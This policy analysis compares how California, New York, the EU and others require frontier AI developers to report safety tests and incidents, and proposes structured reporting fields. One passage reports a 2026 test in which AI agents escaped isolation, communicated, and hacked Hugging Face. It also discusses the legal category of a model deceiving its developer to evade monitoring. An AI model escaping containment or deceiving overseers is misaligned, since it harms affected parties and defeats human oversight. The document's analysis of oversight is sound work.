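The law prescribes no layout, even for items that would fit easily into fields, such as the release date, and these items reveal the least about danger. A developer may put everything in a larger document, such as a system card, so a regulator may have to search a long PDF for the release date. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If an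 expected test result is missing, a reader has to work out whether the developer redacted it, put it in another chapter or never ran the test.

The item on outside evaluators is what remains of a stronger proposal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, reports that California legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York also dropped the requirement from its law. Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois regulators should therefore have a second source to compare with the developer's own results. A developer in California may report that it used no outside evaluator.

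### "Standardized" reporting without a standard

The phrase "standardized, and objective reporting" in SB 53 comes from its opening findings, where the legislature explains why it is acting. The sections that impose duties specify no file format, list of tests or units of measurement. They encourage but do not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their disclosures. In effect, SB 53 standardizes which subjects developers must cover, and each company decides what to report about them.

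This is partly the result of bargaining. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists late changes that simplified the disclosures, moved risk assessments for internal use out of the public reports, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There is also a respectable argument for leaving tests out of a statute, since AI models improve so fast that a test written into the act in 2025 might have been too easy to be informative a year later.

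But lawmakers could have avoided that problem by letting an agency set the fields and update them every year. SB 53 doesn't expressly give any agency this power. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, and to do so annually.

The lack of fields also affects the law's ban on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

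If a developer writes that it tested a model "extensively" for hacking skill, the Attorney General would have to argue about what "extensively" means, and the developer could reply that it used the word in good faith. The case would be much simpler if the developer had reported 40 tasks and its records showed 12. SB 53 doesn't require an independent auditor to check the report or an executive to certify it, so a false figure might go unnoticed for longer than one in a company's annual accounts.

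### The California portal

The portal of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also submit, and large developers' periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. The office's public page describes these two kinds of report but does not list the questions on the form. SB 53 itself specifies four items for an incident report:

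- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

Software could sort reports by the date and the yes-or-no answer about internal use. The other two items are prose. The statute doesn't require separate fields for the model's name and version, the safeguard that failed, the number of people harmed or the developer's correction. The form may ask for these details, but if it doesn't, staff would have to extract them from the description before checking whether the same model had failed twice.

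Developers also have to decide what counts as an incident. SB 53 defines four categories. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The second and third are death or injury from loss of control of a model and from unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

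*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 case that shows how hard the definition may be to apply. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was hurt, the event would probably qualify only under the fourth category. A lawyer could argue that the agents had subverted OpenAI's controls, but another could reply that breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deception, or that the test was designed to elicit hacking. If two developers resolved such doubts differently, one might report more incidents just because it read the law more cautiously.

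The quarterly summaries of internal risk have even less structure, because the law doesn't specify their contents. It requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment in a quarter would seem to have nothing to send.

Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It can pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The provision on sharing does not mention the internal-use summaries, which only staff who need to know their contents may see. The incident reports and the summaries are both exempt from public records requests.

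Cal OES will publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of deadlines, lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Cal OES may find it hard to make the report both anonymous and informative. If it received two incident reports in a year, even a short description of each could reveal the developer to anyone who follows the industry.

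### New York can write its own form

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, brought the act closer to California's SB 53. The act now repeats most of SB 53's subjects, definitions and transparency items, as well as its finding about "standardized" information, and its incident report has the same four items. It also requires large developers to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's list of framework subjects.

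The most relevant differences are in the powers of the new oversight office, DIGIT. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, whose staff are presumably used to standard forms. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that DIGIT can write regulations adding "reporting or publication requirements", including for information after an incident. Without another law, it could probably use this power to ask every developer for the number of tasks in a test, the number solved and the number of attempts allowed.

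DIGIT must also agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer specifies one. DIGIT can share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. An official in one state could then compare what a developer told two regulators, though common fields would make the comparison much faster.

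New York's most structured filing is the disclosure statement, with which a large developer registers. The law lets DIGIT prescribe its form and require whatever information it wants in it. At a minimum, the developer has to give:

- its legal identity and every name it trades under
- its main address and any New York offices
- its major owners, meaning those with at least 5 per cent of a privately held company or 50 per cent of a publicly traded one
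- three people whom officials can contact

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership or any other important detail changes. None of the minimum items concerns safety, but they could help a regulator match records, since it needs to know that two company names refer to the same developer before it compares their reports.

DIGIT opened registration on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after registration opened, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. DIGIT is small. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Fees from large developers will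 fund the office's work, so it may be able to grow, but designing a detailed reporting form will compete with setting up the office.

### The European form and the European report

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the evaluation group METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way and may face more requests for information. The Act's strictest duties start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

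The Code's Model Documentation Form is the closest thing to a structured report in any of these regimes. It has separate entries for facts such as a model's name, release date, size, types of input and output, training computation and energy use, and some entries have boxes to tick. Developers keep the form up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask, so regulators don't automatically build up a database of completed forms. Developers don't use the form to report how dangerous a model is.

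That information belongs in the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory gives the AI Office around the time of release. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the tests, the scoring, and the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities. Where applicable, the developer must compare scores with human performance and with other versions of the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

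This is much more specific than California's "summaries" and would be more useful for a cross-check. The samples let an official see, for example, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it refused. But each developer writes its report as a document, with its own tests and layout, so a regulator comparing six developers' results would still have to build the table by hand.

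The EU also requires more information after an incident:

| | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Optional amendment |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Optional amendment |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

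(Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

EU reports must include the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. In California, the only record could be the first short description, which a developer may write before it knows what went wrong.

The three regulators would also count different events. A signatory whose model weights were stolen would have to tell the AI Office within five days, because the Code counts the theft itself as a serious breach. California and New York would normally require a report only if the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. Adding up incidents across the three regimes would therefore produce a meaningless total, even if the file formats were identical. The Code also requires developers to assess the risk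 of harmful manipulation, which the state laws do not.

### A questionnaire anyone can answer

The G7's reporting framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs, is voluntary. Participating organizations answer 39 questions about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, including how they define and classify AI risks. The OECD publishes the answers.

A fixed list of questions makes it easy to find each organization's answer on a subject, which California's transparency reports don't guarantee. But the answers are largely prose about the organization's general practices. One company might answer a question about testing with a description of its principles, and another with a list of tests for a particular model. Readers can't rank these answers or use them to check a test result in a system card.

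### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have made several frontier AI proposals, including the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, but none had become law by early December 2026. A federal law could change which incident reports the states receive, because both California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still get copies of the federal reports, but California's law does not guarantee this, so Cal OES could lose the reports it now receives.

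Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the most detailed plan for structured filings, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The proposed filings are based on the SEC's quarterly report and its form for important current events. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

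The quarterly filings would cover only the use of AI to automate AI research. ARI singles this out because automation could speed up every other risk and because companies have an incentive to keep the evidence private. A developer would also have to report a material change within four business days of discovering it.

ARI wants the filings to be based on measures that an auditor can check. The main example is the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research. If a developer used 10 million chip-hours on a category in a quarter, and AI systems working on their own used 3 million of them, it would report 30 per cent. An auditor could check that figure against the data center's logs. The developer could also estimate how many hours of human work the AI systems had replaced, but only as a supplement, because the logs would not show that number.

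The filings would also include the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. A high share could still be a poor safeguard if, for example, one employee approved 1,000 outputs in a morning. ARI therefore combines this measure with a test of whether human oversight is meaningful, including whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess the work.

Even an auditable number depends on a clear definition of what to count. Suppose a researcher starts an AI agent in the morning, answers one question from it at noon and reads its results in the evening. A developer could count all of that computing time as autonomous, or none of it. ARI would put the broad categories in the statute and leave the measurement rules to a regulator, which could settle such cases and revise the rules as research methods change. The law would protect developers that corrected their own mistakes in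 good faith, and it would not penalize any developer merely for disclosing something unwelcome.

Most of this data would be confidential. The public would get summaries from the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, plus combined figures for the industry. ARI's plan for safety frameworks is less structured, but it would require developers to express their thresholds as model behavior or evaluation results and to file every framework in a public catalog. If a market for independent examiners developed, two examiners would eventually assess each developer in each area of risk, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review.

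### Developers that already file with the SEC

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's owner, Alphabet, file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC. Software can already read the revenue, research spending and debt figures in these reports and find their tagged cybersecurity sections.

There are no equivalent tags for AI safety. A company may discuss the dangers of its models in the "risk factors" section of its annual report, but the SEC doesn't require tags on that text. The tagged figures also describe whole companies. Alphabet's research spending covers far more than its Gemini models, so an analyst can't tell from it how much the company spent testing one of them for dangerous skills.

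Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and colleagues have argued for governing AI through SEC disclosure. In a 2023 essay, O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argued that regulators should start with the measurements developers already use to run their systems and turn them into standard disclosures, as accounting rules do for business results. The approach has practical advantages because the SEC already has a filing system, a process for writing to companies about weak disclosures, and long experience of punishing false ones. It could require tags on an AI safety section, much as it did for cybersecurity, without building a new portal.

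This route is limited because securities law exists to protect investors. A company generally has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a small chance of a disaster that mostly harms other people may not meet that test, especially if the company has many other sources of profit. Private developers are also largely outside the system of regular public reports. An AI law can cover a developer because of the model it trains, whether or not its shares are publicly traded.

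## What would a structured AI safety report contain?

No current law gives developers a form for their safety test results, but researchers have proposed several ways to record them. A structured report would consist largely of records like the one below, one for each test. This example combines parts of those proposals. Tarn Labs, its model Heron 3 and the LabFix test, which asks how to rescue failed biology experiments, are imaginary.

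| Field | Tarn's entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Tarn Labs, registration number 0417 |
| Model version | heron-3-2026-09-14, same as the released version apart from safeguards |
| Test | LabFix 2.1, all 150 questions |
| Test date | 18 September 2026 |
| Who ran it | First party (the developer) |
| Safeguards during the test | Off |
| Attempts per question | 1 |
| Score | 96 correct, 64% |
| 95% confidence interval | 56% to 72% |
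| Framework threshold | Framework 2.1, biology level 1: 70% |
| Conclusion | Threshold not reached |
| Extra safeguards at release | None |
| Release date | 6 October 2026 |

The registration number and exact model version let software find other records about the same model, because ordinary names don't identify models reliably. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of AI test results whose list of the most-tested models counts "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" separately. Developers also sometimes test an unfinished version of a model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers that do this to estimate how the released version's abilities differ.

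The report also needs to identify the version of each test. The model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because the testers used different software to run it. Developers may also change a test on purpose. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions, which made it harder.

To compare a developer's result with an outsider's, a regulator would look for two records that differ only in the field for who ran the test. The safeguards field shows whether a low score could come from refusals. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a criminal who gets past the safeguards could obtain that answer. Safeguards don't always lower scores, however. In one OpenAI model report, the version with safeguards scored better on two chemical and biological tests than the version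 without them.

The limit on attempts has to match too, since extra tries raise scores. For tests of AI agents, the record should also name the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent with one scaffold and 42.2 per cent with another.

The confidence interval helps a regulator avoid reading too much into small differences between scores. If a rival model scored 70 per cent on the same 150 questions, chance could easily explain the six-point difference.

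A score of 64 per cent is neither alarming nor reassuring without a threshold to compare it with. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers report which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Otherwise a developer could see a result of 64 per cent and then set the threshold at 70.

### Schemas for software, checklists for people

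Every Eval Ever is the closest existing model for such a record. It is a schema, a specification of fields and the values each accepts, and software can read and check every record that follows it. The schema has five blocks:

- the source of the result, including whether the tester was the developer (`first_party`), an independent party (`third_party`) or the person contributing the record (`self`)
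- the model, and how the tester gained access to it
- the settings, such as the limit on the length of an answer
- the results, with their uncertainty and the meaning of the measure
- optionally, the model's answer to each question

Part of Tarn's record would look roughly like this:

```
"schema_version": "0.2.2",
"source_metadata": { "evaluator_relationship": "first_party" },
"model_info": { "id": "tarn/heron-3-2026-09-14" },
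"metric_config": { "lower_is_better": false },
"score_details": { "score": 0.64 }
```

The `lower_is_better` field prevents scores from being misread, since 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language but poor on many coding tests.

If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the schema records it as missing instead of filling in a default. This has shown how much testers leave out. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, and in 98 per cent of them the name of the service that ran the model was missing or marked as unknown. The project accepts incomplete records so that it can include old results, but a regulator could be stricter with new ones.

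The schema also has no main fields for safeguards, framework thresholds or the developer's conclusion. Tarn could put these in a catch-all field for additional details, but they would then be about as hard to compare as custom tags in a financial report.

STREAM covers more of what a safety regulator needs, but it is a checklist for reports written in prose. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the model's abilities were drawn out, how the model performed, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and how the results were interpreted. A person reads the report and awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three reports from spring 2025.

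The STREAM template has blanks for details such as the number of graders, so it would be fairly easy to convert into fields. Tarn's record would benefit from some of STREAM's criteria, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. The 28 criteria cover only the reporting, so a report can satisfy all of them even if the tests are bad.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a shorter document, a summary for human readers with sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. In the paper's sample card for the model Qwen3-4B-Base, every entry in both sections is "N.A". A reader of a long report might never notice that this information was missing.

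*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish the model's response to every question, and offers OpenEval, a machine-readable repository with more than 10.7 million responses. These responses can help readers judge whether a difference in total scores is luck. Suppose the rival model got 105 LabFix questions right and Heron 3 got 96. If the rival answered all of Heron's 96 correctly plus nine more, it is probably better, because if the models were equally good, one of them would get all nine of those extra questions only about once in 256 times. If the rival alone solved 39 questions and Heron alone solved 30, the totals would be the same, but the lead could easily be luck.

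Individual answers can also show that a test is broken. When Batzner and colleagues compared official results for the open model Pythia with their own rerun, they found that the official answers to one reasoning test were empty and had all scored zero. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a fault like that would make the model appear to lack the knowledge.

A list of test results would omit much of what happens inside a company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that developers use for their own research and other sensitive work. Some answers would fit easily into data fields, such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, or how long models usually work without human direction (seconds, minutes,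 hours or days). Others, such as how the developer would respond to worrying behavior, need prose. The paper also proposes that developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would register frontier models before release and confirm or update their entries twice a year. Entries would include model size, training computation, data, security and test results. The registry could show which tests each developer had run, but it would not set mandatory standards, so the results might not be comparable.

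| Proposal | Form |
|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Machine-readable schema for test results |
| OpenEval | Machine-readable schema for individual questions and answers |
| STREAM | Checklist for prose, with a template |
| EvalCards | Short form for human readers |
| Internal deployments | List of questions, with a mixture of numbers and prose |
| Model registry | Government database, with fields but no required tests |

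### Five rules for one filing

Every Eval Ever's software already checks for required fields, permitted values and the right types of data. A regulator could add rules about safety:

1. Every required field has a value or a stated reason for its absence.
2. The percentage matches the number of correct answers, and lies within its own confidence interval.
3. The developer tested the model after creating that version and before releasing it.
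4. The threshold matches the framework version in force on the release date.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the record names at least one extra safeguard in place at release.

Tarn's record is complete. Its arithmetic is right, because 96 divided by 150 is 0.64, and its dates are in a possible order. (Another date rule could enforce the EU Code's general requirement, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarizes, that developers update reports on their most capable models at least every six months.)

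The record fails the rule on thresholds. Suppose that Tarn adopted version 2.2 of its framework on 1 October, lowering the biology threshold from 70 per cent to 60, but cited the old version when it released Heron 3 five days later. To catch this, the regulator's software needs a table of each developer's thresholds and the dates on which they applied, so developers would have to file part of their frameworks as data too. Software could run this simple cross-check as soon as the filing arrives.

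When Tarn corrects the threshold to 60 per cent, the record fails the rule on safeguards. The original filing passed that rule only because 64 per cent was below the original threshold of 70 per cent. Tarn now has to change its conclusion and either name a safeguard or explain why it released the model without one.

The regulator also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. The upper end of Tarn's confidence interval was 72 per cent, so a rule based on it would have required a safeguard even under the old threshold. Such a rule would be more cautious, but it would also penalize developers for using short tests, which have wider intervals. That penalty may be a useful incentive to run longer tests.

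In practice, a threshold can depend on several kinds of evidence. In an invented example in STREAM, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, which include outscoring human experts on tests and the views of an expert panel. Software can count how many conditions are met, but it cannot tell whether the panel was right.

### Facts that fit and judgements that don't

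Dates, versions, scores and incident counts fit well in fields, provided all developers count the same way. So do some facts about how a developer reached its decision. Tarn could report that its safety team had 12 days to study the results, or that three of the team's eight members disagreed with the conclusion. The reasons those three gave would need a text field, and an official would have to read it.

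A field can also record "threshold not reached", but deciding whether the threshold was sensible takes judgement. Multiple-choice questions about failed experiments may be a poor guide to whether a novice could make a dangerous virus. In its plan for a working group on biological evaluations, NTI (2026) distinguishes what a test examines, such as a model or its safeguards, from what the findings can establish, and notes that none of these evaluations measures biological risk directly.

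Safeguards raise the same difficulty. A developer can record that a model has an "output filter", but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. A field for "safeguard effective: yes" would therefore present the developer's opinion as if it were a measurement. A better report would have fields for the testers' hours and successful attacks, next to a text field for the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

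The text field should have a clear question. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain the purpose of a test and the uses it should inform. If every developer answered a question about purpose and use in the same place, an official could at least compare the answers quickly.

### Fields that only the regulator would see

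A public record of a dangerous-capability test could help the people whom the test is meant to guard against. It could also reveal business plans to competitors. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body of AI developers, sorts information into three tiers: public, for trusted networks, and private. Together with the proposal on internal deployments, it suggests a division like this:

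| Information | Public record | Regulator's copy | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | A harmless example | The full private test and the model's answers | Security |
| Ways to exploit a model | Nothing until the developer fixes them | The method and the model affected | Security |
| Biological training data | Whether the developer excluded certain kinds | Details, where officials need them | Security and trade secrecy |
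| Computing power for internal models | A summary of the trend | The number of chip-hours | Trade secrecy |

The proposals differ on how much developers should publish about the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities. STREAM asks developers to describe their prompts, tools and extra training publicly unless the details are sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum would share most of this only within trusted networks, although it acknowledges that many experts would make it public. A possible compromise is to publish the general type of method and the hours testers spent.

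The Forum would also let some decisions about secrecy depend on the result. But if developers withhold a score only when it is alarming, readers will learn to treat a blank as an alarming score. A regulator could avoid this by deciding in advance which fields are confidential for every model, but that would hide some harmless results.

Someone also has to check what developers withhold. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, objects that the developer would both write the report and decide what to leave out. Khan wants the regulator to have a confidential, unredacted copy and someone to settle disputes over redactions. With the full copy, a regulator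 could run its rules on every field, including those the public can't see.

### Standardize now or wait?

A standard set too early can preserve weak tests. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of toxic language, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. If a law had required that test, developers might still be reporting it.

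Some important things also have no good test yet. Khan notes that there are no accepted measures of loss of control or of how far AI is speeding up its own development. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves out how to interpret results, most safeguard tests and the special problems of testing agents, which are among the subjects a safety regulator would care about most.

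Google DeepMind and Anthropic favor industry-led standards. They argue that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Developers know the tests best, but industry-led standards would also give them more influence over how regulators compare them, which is a reason for caution.

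Unless structured reporting starts now, reports will stay hard to compare, and each new generation of models will add more results that can't be compared. GovAI wants a common standard for safeguards against biological misuse for this reason. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM as "version 1" and expected to correct it. Khan has doubts about measurement, but she considers transparency reports the easiest part of OpenAI's plan to set up, because Congress could build on existing reports and the disclosure rules in California and the EU. A regulator could act on both of her views by requiring the date, version and settings of every test now and leaving loss of control as a text field until someone finds a good measure.

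Box-ticking is harder to prevent. STREAM asks for specific facts, such as whether anyone independently reviewed a test's answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the developers made the test. A developer can still give a true but useless answer, but has less room to do so.

Versioned schemas help keep a reporting format from locking in weak tests. Each record in Every Eval Ever includes its schema version, and a new version can add fields without changing old records. The schema has a field for a test's name but doesn't require any particular test, so developers can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new format.

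However, changing tests breaks comparisons over time. Suppose Heron 3 scored 64 per cent on LabFix 2.1 and its successor scores 55 per cent on the harder LabFix 3. Those numbers don't show whether the new model is better. If Tarn also runs Heron 3 on LabFix 3 and it scores 40 per cent, the improvement is clear. Whenever a developer replaces a test, a regulator could require it to run the older model on the new test too, as long as that model is still available.

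A regulator would also find it harder to issue new versions than a volunteer project does. The maintainers of Every Eval Ever can add a field after discussing it among themselves. As Khan points out, a US federal agency that changes binding requirements generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. That process lets outsiders object if developers try to weaken the fields, but it could easily take longer than the time between two generations of models.

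## What have comparisons of AI developers' reports already found?

Without standard filings, researchers have structured parts of the public record themselves. Some used software to line up test scores from many sources, while others closely read and scored safety frameworks and system cards. They found missing test settings, conflicting scores, and promises that developers had weakened without fully announcing the change.

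### Matching 102,000 test results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined the results in the Every Eval Ever database with descriptions of the tests and models. In June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 tests.

Before comparing scores, the software must identify which ones belong to the same model, which different sources might call "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It first looks for the exact spelling in a table of known names. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro" matches "mmlu pro". If there is still no match, it removes a few known endings, such as those that mark a compressed copy of a model. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to check.

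The researchers checked 200 randomly chosen names of each kind by hand. The software got 98.3 per cent of model names right, 86.7 per cent of names of measures (such as accuracy) and only 77.4 per cent of test names. If it merges two different tests, it creates a false disagreement, and if it splits one test in two, it hides a possible comparison. The software may also do worse on new names, because the researchers refined its rules on the same data.

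The software files "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under GPT-4o and keeps the date in a separate field, which helps a reader who wants every GPT-4o score in one place. But if two organizations tested versions from different months, they could seem to disagree about the same model. A safety regulator would do better to match exact versions first and use the family name only for searching.

### Missing settings

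Reuel and colleagues counted 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a measure. In 96.5 per cent of them, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. For most tests, they looked only for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for the plan and limits of the evaluation, which were missing every time.

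The database had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a test. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. However, the database takes some of its results from leaderboards, which may copy a score without the settings. A developer could have published the temperature in a PDF that never reached the database. Software can't use a setting that is missing from the database, but its absence doesn't prove that the developer failed to report it.

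A similar problem affects the study's figure for documentation. The median test had 10.7 per cent of the 28 fields that describe a test and its results filled in. Only 211 of the 635 tests had a matching description from the project that supplies many of those fields. Among the tests that GPT-5 had taken, those with a description had 93 per cent of the fields filled in, and the others had 11 per cent. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing entries in one database, and the missing information may well exist in the papers that introduced the tests.

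### When two organizations disagree

For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of a model and a test, only one party had reported a result, so second opinions are rare whether the first came from the developer or an outsider. Most of the results come from outsiders. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, developers reported 27 and others reported 186.

When several organizations reported the same measure for the same model and test, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of 181 such cases (51.9 per cent), the scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the measure's range, or five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. Reuel and colleagues also found a gap that large in only 7.2 per cent of all model-and-test pairs with more than one reporter. This figure is probably lower because many of those pairs have no scores that the software can compare. For example, one source's results on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge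 test, are stored as "COT correct" and other sources' as "accuracy", so the software treats them as different measures. The higher figure better reflects how often comparable scores conflict, but the 181 cases are a tiny part of the collection and may not be typical of it.

GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranges from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent across three organizations. A reader who looked at only one organization's figure would miss this gap, which becomes visible when software puts all three in one table.

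The largest gaps between reported scores can result from ambiguous model names. On MMLU-Pro, the collection has scores of 20.9 and 61.8 per cent from two organizations for "Llama 3.2". Meta released models ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters under that name, so the organizations may have tested different ones.

Testers can also get different scores from the same model. LLaMA 65B, a model from 2023, scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that programs can mark in several ways. One program might check which letter, from A to D, the model assigns the highest probability, while another compares the probabilities it assigns to the full text of each answer. These differences can produce a 15-point gap without any cheating or mistakes. Batzner and colleagues keep both scores in their database, along with the details that explain the gap.

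They found subtler causes when they reran 14 tests on three older models and compared each answer's score with the official one:

- In a test that asks whether two product listings describe the same item, a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. The same instructions then picked out different questions, so the official and repeated results had none in common.
- In a test of factual knowledge, only about 92 per cent of the individual scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the answers.

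A separate comparison used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. One program gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 and another gave it 8.79. The predictions were equally good, but the scores differed because one program averaged the errors over words and the other over tokens, the smaller pieces of text that models process.

The five-point threshold is crude because it does not account for a test's length. On a test with 33 questions, a difference of two answers moves the score by six points and triggers a flag. On a test with thousands of questions, a four-point gap could be real and important but would not be flagged. A regulator could set the threshold for each test based on its length and how much scores vary when the same laboratory repeats it.

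### Promises that changed

A regulator can also compare a developer's current documents with its earlier ones. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions, then traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that the developer will, or may, do something.

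The study counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer will publish, or what happens after a given test result. Rewording that leaves the commitment equally strong doesn't count. Zhu's "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that someone who read only the developer's explanation wouldn't learn about.

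Suppose that Tarn Labs, the imaginary developer of Heron 3, makes ten material changes to its framework. In its explanation, it describes four of them clearly. It covers three more by saying that the rules on outside testing "have been updated", without saying whether they became stricter or looser. It leaves out the last three. On the lenient count, only the three omitted changes are silent, so the rate of silent changes is 30 per cent. The strict count also includes the three vague ones, which raises the rate to 60 per cent.

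The real figures are close to these. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation in prose or as a list. Together, these eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The rate was 64 per cent on the strict count and 30 per cent on the lenient one.

| Revision | Explanation | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
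| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
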